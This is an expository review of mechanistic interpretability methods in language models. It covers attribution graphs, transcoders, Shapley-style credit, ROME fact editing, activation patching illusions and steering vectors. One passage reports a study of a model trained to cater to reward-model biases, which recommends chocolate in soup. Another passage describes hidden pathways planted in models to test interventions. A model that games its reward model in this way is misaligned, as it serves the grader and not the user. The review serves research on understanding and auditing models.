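Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how language models complete prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They wrote 106 prompts covering ten kinds of fact and worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. For each attention head, and for the MLP blocks together, they calculated how much the output directly adds to the logit of each possible answer. A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it reads from, so they could also split its contribution between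 the subject ("The Colosseum") and the relation ("is in the country of"). They found four mechanisms:

- Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and promote words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads read from "country of" and promote many countries, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP blocks at the final position also promote many countries.

Suppose the subject heads together add 2 logits to each of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads together add 2 to each of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has the highest total, 4, although each group adds just as much to its other candidate. The real model's second- and third-ranked answers, "Albania" and "Rome", fit this pattern. Subject heads also promote irrelevant answers. For example, one still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

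Chughtai and colleagues counted a head as a subject head if the subject supplied more than ten times as much of the head's contribution as the relation did, a cut-off they call somewhat arbitrary. Their results are good evidence that several mechanisms contribute to one answer, but Chughtai and colleagues didn't try to measure how important each mechanism is.

Arithmetic involves many more parts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and looked most closely at Llama3-8B. Using activation patching, they found a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLP blocks. With everything else set to average values, the circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance. In each of 16 middle and late layers, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer) were enough to keep performance high, for a total of about 3,200 neurons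 for each of the four operations.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and promotes all the numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron raises the logit of the right answer, 158, only slightly and may also raise the logits of many wrong answers, but together they raise the logit of 158 the most.

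Deleting all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. The neurons for other patterns still supported the right answer. The model's mistakes also seem to happen when the neurons' combined contribution is too small. Prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the right answer.

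Whether the parts' contributions can be added together depends on how one measures the behaviour. Chughtai and colleagues imagine a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the logit for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is +0.5 for 12 and −0.5 for 8, so the model gets both right. The two parts contribute equally and separately to the logit for 12, but they form an AND circuit if one measures only whether the answer is right, because removing either part makes the model wrong about 12.

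### How an attribution graph is built

Both of those studies looked for the parts involved in one type of task. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe a five-step method for tracing the features behind a single answer to any prompt. They apply it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

1. **Train substitutes for the MLP blocks.** A cross-layer transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the MLP blocks will output instead of reconstructing what goes in. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

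$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The sum means a feature can write to its own layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

2. **Add the errors back.** The researchers run the model on one prompt and record the difference between each MLP block's real output and the prediction. These differences enter the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation.

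3. **Freeze the attention weights.** The researchers hold these weights, and the divisors in the normalisation steps, at their values from that run. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

4. **Draw the edges.** The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength $A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight connecting them on this prompt.

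5. **Prune the graph.** Let $M$ contain the absolute strengths of the edges, scaled so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. The influence of every node on every other, along paths of all lengths, is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes about nine nodes in ten.

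Before pruning, the resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that prompt, since the errors are different for every input. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with its largest transcoder and no error nodes, it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. They excluded easy prompts, where the original's confidence was at least 80%.

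Two scores measure how much the graph depends on error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) defines the completeness score as the share of a node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. One of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The best design in *Cross-Layer TopK* scored 0.902 and 0.617.

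The second score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If every node gets 10% of its input from errors, tracing the output back through five steps accounts for only 59% of it ($0.9^5$).

Neither score covers what the method freezes, so a graph can score well and still miss the main step of a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, but not why the attention heads read from that position, which is the interesting part of the mechanism.

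### A fact and a sum, traced

The graphs support the earlier findings on factual recall. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model's graph has two main paths to "basketball". One starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, and the other starts from the name and promotes basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly weakened the answer but had much less effect on the other path.

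Haiku also uses more than one path to add numbers. When it computes 36 + 59, some features work out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, getting the tens digit right but the last digit wrong. They call this mechanism a "Graph of Heuristics" because the simple patterns that Nikankin and colleagues found feed into one another.

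In a 2025 report on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describe similar results for GPT-2. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. Some features promote suitable numbers only when the first year ends in a number close to 11. Another group promotes large numbers whatever the first year is, and one feature promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't seem to help.

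However, the number of parts in such an explanation depends partly on the tool used to find them. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note that Kantamneni and co-authors found evidence that models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by trigonometry. Transcoders turn the same computation into a table of separate features for different combinations of inputs, because they are trained to use few features at a time and not to preserve the geometry. The same computation may therefore be described as hundreds of small causes or as a single procedure.

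Ameisen and colleagues found the same kind of splitting in words. They collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had even more specialised features. The team grouped related features by hand to make their graphs readable.

### From the graph to the published diagram

For one prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues show how completeness falls as they prune more heavily, with every removed node counted as an error:

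| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Published diagrams are simpler still. Pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which the researchers combine into a few labelled boxes and arrows. They leave out features that seem boring, such as those indicating that the prompt is a maths problem, even if the model's answer depends on them. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for. The 0.70 in the table applies to a graph with 55 nodes, not to a diagram drawn from it. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten of the original graph's nodes, so a published diagram leaves out at least that proportion.

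In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method for case studies of Haiku. They estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. They say that even in these examples they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Although the estimate of a quarter is subjective and nobody knows how representative the prompts were, it is candid and comes from people who know the method well.

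They also found several mechanisms at work on almost every prompt they could trace at least in part. The prompts they couldn't trace seem unlikely to have simpler causes, although tracing may have failed on some for reasons other than complexity. In one failed trace, a user had disguised a request for malware with odd spelling, and nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. The researchers could see that Haiku refused, but not how it had recognised the request.

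A graph is also only a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested it by ablating features in the original model on 20 prompts. A feature's influence on a later feature in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with its measured effect, which is good but leaves room for mistakes. When they perturbed the original model and the replacement model used to build the graph in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but then diverged.

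*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that nobody can compute a model's output from an attribution graph alone, because an edge gives the strength of an influence but not the function that connects the two nodes. Suppose two edges contribute 6 and 4 to a feature. The graph shows the same strengths whether the feature's threshold is 3, so that either edge is enough to activate it (an OR circuit), or 8, so that it needs both (an AND circuit).

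### Fifteen features in GPT-2 small

*From Correlation to Cause* (Caleb Munigety, May 2026) measures the coverage of a set of features in several ways. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on GPT-2 small's layer 9 activations at the final position of prompts from the Mary and John task. The prompts used 16 names. For every name, at least one feature was strongly active when the name was the right answer and much less active when it was the repeated, wrong one. By the usual standards, a researcher could label such a feature for Mary "the answer is Mary".

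He then asked how much of the activation these features capture. If $h$ is the real activation and $\hat{h}$ is its reconstruction from a chosen set of features, the fraction of variance explained is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{var}(h - \hat{h})}{\mathrm{var}(h)}$$

The whole autoencoder explained 99.7% of the variance across 500 new prompts, while the 15 features most selective for a name explained 30.7%. The rest presumably carries information about the place, the object, the word order and other things that nobody has interpreted.

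Removing one of these features lowered the logit difference by about 0.67 on average when its own name was the answer, and hardly changed it otherwise. Removing all 15 lowered the average logit difference by 10%, from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still gave the right name in 98.4% of cases.

Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways, but the test can't establish this by itself. Each of the 15 features responds mainly to one name, so most of them have little to do with the answer on a given prompt. Removing all 15 is therefore a much milder intervention than removing 15 features that all contribute to the answer. Later attention heads can also still copy the right name from earlier in the sentence, which would be redundancy between heads rather than among the 15 features.

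Across ten features, the more selective ones tended to have smaller causal effects (correlation −0.56). Munigety measured selectivity by dividing a feature's average activation when its name was the right answer by its average when its name was the wrong answer. The feature for "Sid" had a ratio of 321, but removing it caused a drop of only 0.34 logits. The feature for "Jane" had a ratio of 19, and removing it caused a drop of 1.16.

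With ten features, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in eleven. Without the two most selective features, the correlation shrinks to −0.24. The paper also states that the three most selective features have the three smallest effects, but by its own figures the third-smallest effect (0.41) belongs to "Dan", the least selective of the ten. The results show that a researcher can't infer a feature's effect from its selectivity, but they don't establish that selective features matter less.

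### Variance, performance and responsibility

The same 15 features therefore account for 31% of the variance in the activations, 10% of the logit difference (measured by how much it falls when they are removed), and less than 2% of the accuracy. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things.

Variance explained measures how well the named parts reconstruct the model's activations. It counts every difference between prompts, whether or not later parts of the model use it, and leaves out anything that stays the same. If a direction has the same value on every prompt in the sample, because a name always comes next, it adds nothing to the variance, yet the model may fail without it. The finding by Cutler and colleagues that economic news explains about a third of the variance in monthly stock returns is a similar figure, but it concerns the outcome itself rather than an intermediate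 step.

Faithfulness and denoising scores measure how much performance is recovered. High variance explained doesn't guarantee a high score. The transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of only about 11.5%, but it matched the model's next token on just half of the test prompts. Small errors in the wrong place can change the output, and they grow as they pass through the layers. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that adding a direct linear connection to single-layer transcoders improved their reconstructions but not their replacement scores. Further training that brought the replacement model's outputs closer to the original's didn't raise those scores either.

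The percentage of performance recovered by restoring a part can't be read as that part's share of the behaviour either, because it can exceed 100% or be negative. In Munigety's patching experiment, restoring head 9 of layer 9 recovered 102% of the gap between the corrupted and the clean run. Two other name movers recovered 32% and 11%, and head 7 of layer 10 scored −54%.

People usually want to know a part's causal responsibility, meaning how much of the answer it produced while all the other parts were working too. A part's contribution to the logits is a natural measure of this, but a part with a small contribution can still determine the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that researchers had trained to cater to known biases in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. One of these biases is a preference for recipes with chocolate. When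 a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly, and features for recipes in general contributed more. Yet when the researchers pushed the bias features below zero, the answer changed to "vegetables". Pushing a feature below zero does more than remove it, so the experiment overstates what the features did in the original run. Still, it shows that the size of a part's contribution in the graph is a poor guide to whether changing that part will change the answer.

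### Dividing the credit

One way to turn effects into shares comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team. Imagine switching on the parts of a model one at a time, and crediting each part with the improvement it brings. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders. In the form that *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses, with some letters changed, the value of part $k$ out of $m$ parts is

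$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_k^{\pi} \cup \{k\}) - v(P_k^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all $m!$ orders, $P_k^{\pi}$ is the set of parts that come before $k$ in that order, and $v(P)$ is the score when only the parts in $P$ are on. The values always add up to the total improvement. That paper applies the formula to a classifier that uses a model's attention heads to predict whether the model's answer is correct, so the values describe the classifier's prediction, not how the model produced the answer.

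In the earlier example, A and B can each supply the same 8 points, and C supplies 2 more. Shapley values give A and B 4 points each and C 2, which corrects the ranking error.

The shares do worse on the two-part model with a score of 10. If either part alone is enough, the part added first gets 10 and the other gets 0, so each averages 5 over the two orders. If both are necessary, the first gets 0 and the second gets 10, and each again averages 5. Someone who reads only the shares can't tell whether removing one part would destroy the behaviour or leave it intact.

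The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974) that such shares often have no meaning. He was criticising attempts to measure how much of a human trait is due to genes and how much to environment. Causes have separate shares only if their effects add. If two people build a wall by laying bricks side by side, we can divide the credit by counting the bricks each laid, but we cannot do this if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks. Lewontin also pointed out that shares of variance depend on the population. Genes will account for most of the variance if everyone grows up in nearly the same environment, and for less if environments differ more.

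An attention head multiplies the information at a position by that position's weight. Suppose that the weight on "Mary" is 0.9 and that the information there is worth 4 logits at full weight, so the head contributes 3.6. Because the two are multiplied, nothing in the model determines how much of the 3.6 is due to each. How much of the variance each explains depends on the prompts. If the weight hardly varies across them, the information will explain nearly all the variance, and vice versa.

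Shapley values can divide the credit between the weight and the information, but the shares depend on what "off" means. If switching off the weight sets it to 0, and switching off the information makes it worth 0 logits, each gets 1.8 logits. If switching off the weight instead leaves it at an average value of 0.3, the information alone is worth 1.2, and the shares become 1.2 for the weight and 2.4 for the information. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses Shapley values to split a head's importance between the query and the key, whose match sets the weight, and the value, which is the information the head copies. In that method, "off" means using the activation from a contrasting prompt. The shares add up to the head's total importance, but they could change with a different contrasting prompt.

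Lewontin's objection is weaker where effects add. Factual recall may be such a case, at least for the direct contributions to the logits, and someone could measure the shares there that Chughtai and colleagues did not measure. Those shares would hold only for the prompts tested. When Munigety reworded the Mary and John sentences, the name features were still strongly active, but removing one caused an average drop of 0.42 logits, compared with 0.89 with the original wording.

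Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), which doesn't divide a total. They ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the part in question. If the smallest such number is $k$, the part's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

If someone wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the winner's voters has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result by switching sides. If the vote is 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before one more voter's switch could change the result, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6.

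For the two-part model, with a full score of 10 as the outcome, the measures compare as follows:

| How A and B combine | Shapley values | Degrees of responsibility | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 5 and 5 | 1/2 and 1/2 | +10 |
| Both are necessary (AND) | 5 and 5 | 1 and 1 | −10 |
| They add | 6 and 4 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

Degrees of responsibility distinguish OR from AND, but they are the same for AND as for parts whose effects add, and they don't show that A contributes more than B. The interaction distinguishes all three cases but doesn't measure how much either part contributes. A researcher therefore has to report each part's separate effect as well as the interaction to describe how the two parts work together.

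Degrees of responsibility also require a yes-or-no outcome, so they depend on the threshold for that outcome. Suppose part A adds 6 to a score, part B adds 4, and the behaviour counts as present if the score is at least 3. Either part is enough on its own, so each has a degree of 1/2. If the threshold is 8, both parts are necessary and each has a degree of 1. If it is 5, A has a degree of 1 and B has 0. In a language model, the threshold is the runner-up's score. A head that adds 1 logit to "Italy" has a degree of 1 if "Albania" is half a logit behind, but if "Albania" is five logits behind, several other contributions would have to disappear before removing that head changed the answer.

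## If changing a feature changes the behaviour, is that feature the cause?

Researchers often change one part of a model and watch what the model does, instead of measuring how much each part contributes. If they amplify a feature and the model's film reviews become more cheerful, they have shown that the feature can make a review cheerful, but not that the model's cheerful reviews normally come from it. In ordinary reviews, the feature might be inactive while other parts of the model supply the tone.

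The best-known dispute about this inference concerns the facts that models store, such as where a landmark is. Researchers use one method to find where a model stores a fact and another to rewrite that fact, so they can check whether the two methods agree.

### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that corrupts the original prompt with noise instead of using a second prompt. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". The experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model will probably answer wrongly, then restores one activation to its clean value and measures how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

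Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP blocks at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

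This location always spanned several layers. Park and Jo explain in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) that restoring one layer's MLP output has little effect, so researchers restore several adjacent layers together.

To test their proposal, Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite facts in one MLP block. The last step in such a block multiplies its neurons' activations, $k$, by a matrix of weights, $W$, to give the block's output. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), takes the average activations $k_*$ at the end of the subject's name. It then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. Finally, it changes the weights to

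$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying this by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes how the neurons' activations vary together in ordinary text, and including it keeps the disturbance to other stored facts small.

In a standard test, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer for 99.8% of the edited statements. In a harder test with false statements, the edits also carried over to paraphrases and mostly didn't affect other subjects. Meng and colleagues took the results as confirmation that these MLP blocks play an important role in storing facts.

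### Edits that work in the wrong layer

If an edit succeeds because it reaches the place where the model stores the fact, it should work best where tracing finds the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, gets right. Editors usually work on layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine different layers and scored the result as

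$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it.

ROME's edits scored an average of 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing located there more strongly (correlation −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

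When nearly every edit succeeds, tracing has little variation left to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the gap between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is almost the same situation as causal tracing itself.

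Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit elsewhere can then override the original. Suppose six early layers each add 1 logit to "Seattle". An edit in a later layer that adds 10 logits to "Paris" will change the answer, even though that layer contributed nothing to "Seattle". Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. If so, a successful edit in one of these layers can't show that the original fact was there.

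Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where a model carries information rather than where to change it. They also note that ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject, which tracing had singled out, than at other tokens.

Later work has mostly supported them. Park and Jo compared ordinary language models with masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks instead of predicting the next token. In the diffusion models, both tracing and editing pointed to MLP blocks in early to middle layers at the last subject token. But the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those found by tracing, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them. Tracing can narrow the search without identifying the exact layer to edit.

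The traced layer for a single fact can change with the wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These are only a few examples, but they show that a mismatch between tracing and editing could come from either method.

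*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends localisation but criticises how researchers had done it. Methods that rank parts by their effect on the output, including causal tracing, tend to pick parts that turn a recalled fact into an answer. The paper argues that edits are more robust if they target the parts that look up the fact. This may be right, but researchers rarely have an independent record of where a model stores anything. *LACUNA* (2026) warns that comparing two localisation methods shows only whether they agree, so it offers a testbed in which the location is known.

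### How a patch can open a dormant pathway

A successful edit doesn't even require the edited part to have been doing anything relevant. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for patching along a single direction. If $h$ is the activation on the current input, $h'$ is the activation on another input, and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

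$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

so only the amount of activation along $v$ changes.

Their example is a tiny network that outputs whatever number $x$ it receives. It has three hidden units, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

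Suppose an experimenter runs the network on $x = 1$ and patches in values from a run on $x' = 5$. The activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Let $v$ be the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2},\, 0)$.

1. The amounts along $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$, a difference of $4/\sqrt{2}$.
2. Multiplying this difference by $v$ gives $(2, 2, 0)$.
3. Adding it to the original activation gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $0 \times 3 + 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$.

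| What the experimenter patches | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units, completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction $v$ between them | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along $v$ therefore works as well as patching the third unit, although neither of the units that make up $v$ normally carries the signal to the output. The difference between the two inputs comes from the first unit, and the patch adds half of it to the second, giving that unit a value that no real input produces.

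Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. In the MLP block of layer 8, the search found a direction that seemed to carry information about which name came first. Patching along it lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole block raised it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output, the drop from patching along it shrank to 13.5%.

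An MLP block has room for many such directions. In GPT-2 small, it has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activations have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which can't contain any learned information about names.

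The same mechanism could explain why ROME works in so many layers. For layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues constructed changes along one direction that closely matched ROME's edits. Without the disconnected part of the direction, these changes had rewrite scores below 0.001. This is a reason not to treat a successful edit as evidence that the edited layer already stored the fact, but it doesn't count against ROME as an editing tool, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

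### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information and criticise both the test and the experiments.

In the tiny network, the third unit is plainly the right answer, but it would count as an illusion under this test. Removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output left only 20% of the patch's effect, while the misleading direction $v$ keeps 40%. Those figures are without rescaling the remaining vector to length 1. With rescaling, both keep 100%. Either way, the test doesn't single out the misleading direction in the network that was meant to illustrate it, whereas completely patching the first two units does.

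Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. But a large fall in the logit difference can leave every answer unchanged. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, for instance, the logit difference halves but that name is still the more likely one. Makelov and colleagues anticipated the objection, arguing that three components with a 50% effect each would together reverse the answer. That is a good reason not to dismiss partial effects, but it doesn't explain why patching the whole block has no such effect.

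A block could contain two sets of activations that each carry the signal and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues concede that patching alone can't rule this out, but they find it implausible that so many blocks would contain such pairs, and the result with random weights supports their view. Reporting only the 46.7% would misrepresent what the block does in the intact model.

The reply also contains evidence that the real signal has several sources. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction on the combined attention output of layer 8, patching changed the answer in about 48% of cases. When they trained one on each head separately, the figure was 0% every time. They counted only changed answers, so a head that supplied a third of the necessary shift would also score 0%. The result is therefore consistent both with heads that each contribute part of the signal and with a signal that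 exists only in their combination.

### Planting a wrong mechanism on purpose

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) generalised the problem and defined a hidden pathway as any part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active and affects behaviour under an intervention. In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions use such a pathway. Liu and Chen therefore added hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers stayed the same. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off after an intervention to see whether its success had depended on them.

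In one of Liu and Chen's tasks, models continued sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When they ran distributed alignment search on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, the pathways supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the cases where the search succeeded. This shows that a search for an effective intervention will use a shortcut if there is one. Because Liu and Chen had made these shortcuts powerful, the result doesn't measure how common shortcuts are.

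Checking whether a patched activation still resembles natural ones didn't work well as a safeguard. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures identified patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism less accurately than chance. Liu and Chen got better results by forcing each later neuron back into the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and measuring how much of the model's preference disappeared. This test worked well unless every neuron stayed within its natural range and only their combination was unusual.

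In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons being outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for a subject–verb agreement search that Liu and Chen had barred from using the genuine signal. Interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism in a way this test can detect therefore seem rare in the smaller models, at least with ordinary methods. The Qwen cases are only candidates for this kind of success, and the test could have missed pathways that use unusual combinations of activations within the natural range.

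### Random heads that work as well as chosen ones

A simple control for any claim about location is to edit other locations and see whether that works too. Wang and Veitch did this for truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), using Alpaca-7B and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Earlier researchers had picked the 16 attention heads, out of the model's 1,024, whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction to these heads made the model's answers more truthful.

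Wang and Veitch first applied the same kind of edit to 16 random heads, repeated this 16 times, and found that it had much less effect than editing the chosen heads. But this comparison favoured the chosen heads, because the same activation statistics determined both which heads to edit and which direction to add. So they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the chosen heads then worked about as well as retraining the whole model for truthfulness, but in many cases editing the random heads did too.

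They then trained edits for 24 random heads, one at a time. For five of these heads, editing that head alone matched the fully retrained model, though none of the five had stood out for separating true answers from false ones. If they had tested only one of the five, they could have claimed that it was the truthfulness head.

Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits provide "little to no evidence" of where a behaviour is located. This seems right for trained edits, because training can create a new mechanism in a head that had none. The conclusion is less secure for simpler edits, which have less freedom to create one. Location also mattered to some extent, since 19 of the 24 single-head edits did not match the retrained model.

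Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, deliberately reduce this freedom by multiplying existing activations by learned numbers instead of adding new vectors. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, that means learning 912 numbers instead of about 1.46 million. When they repeatedly learned vectors to add, the vectors pointed in different directions each time. Stoehr and colleagues say that an effective intervention may be necessary for believing a claim about where a behaviour is located, but isn't sufficient, because interventions elsewhere may work equally well. It isn't always necessary either, because a backup component can take over when the one responsible is changed.

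### Steering works on average but not on every input

If a feature were the cause of a behaviour, one would expect amplifying it to have a similar effect on most inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes and personality. For each behaviour, they computed a steering vector as the average difference between activations with an answer that shows the behaviour ($y^+$) and one that doesn't ($y^-$):

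$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

For honesty, $x$ might be "Is the sky often blue?", with "Yes" as $y^+$ and "No" as $y^-$. They then added $s$ to the residual stream of Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 and measured how much the logit difference between the two answers changed.

On average, steering moved answers in the intended direction, but for about a third of all questions it moved them the other way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. An average can hide such reversals. If steering shifts three answers by +3, +1 and −1 logits, the mean shift is +1, even though one answer moved the wrong way.

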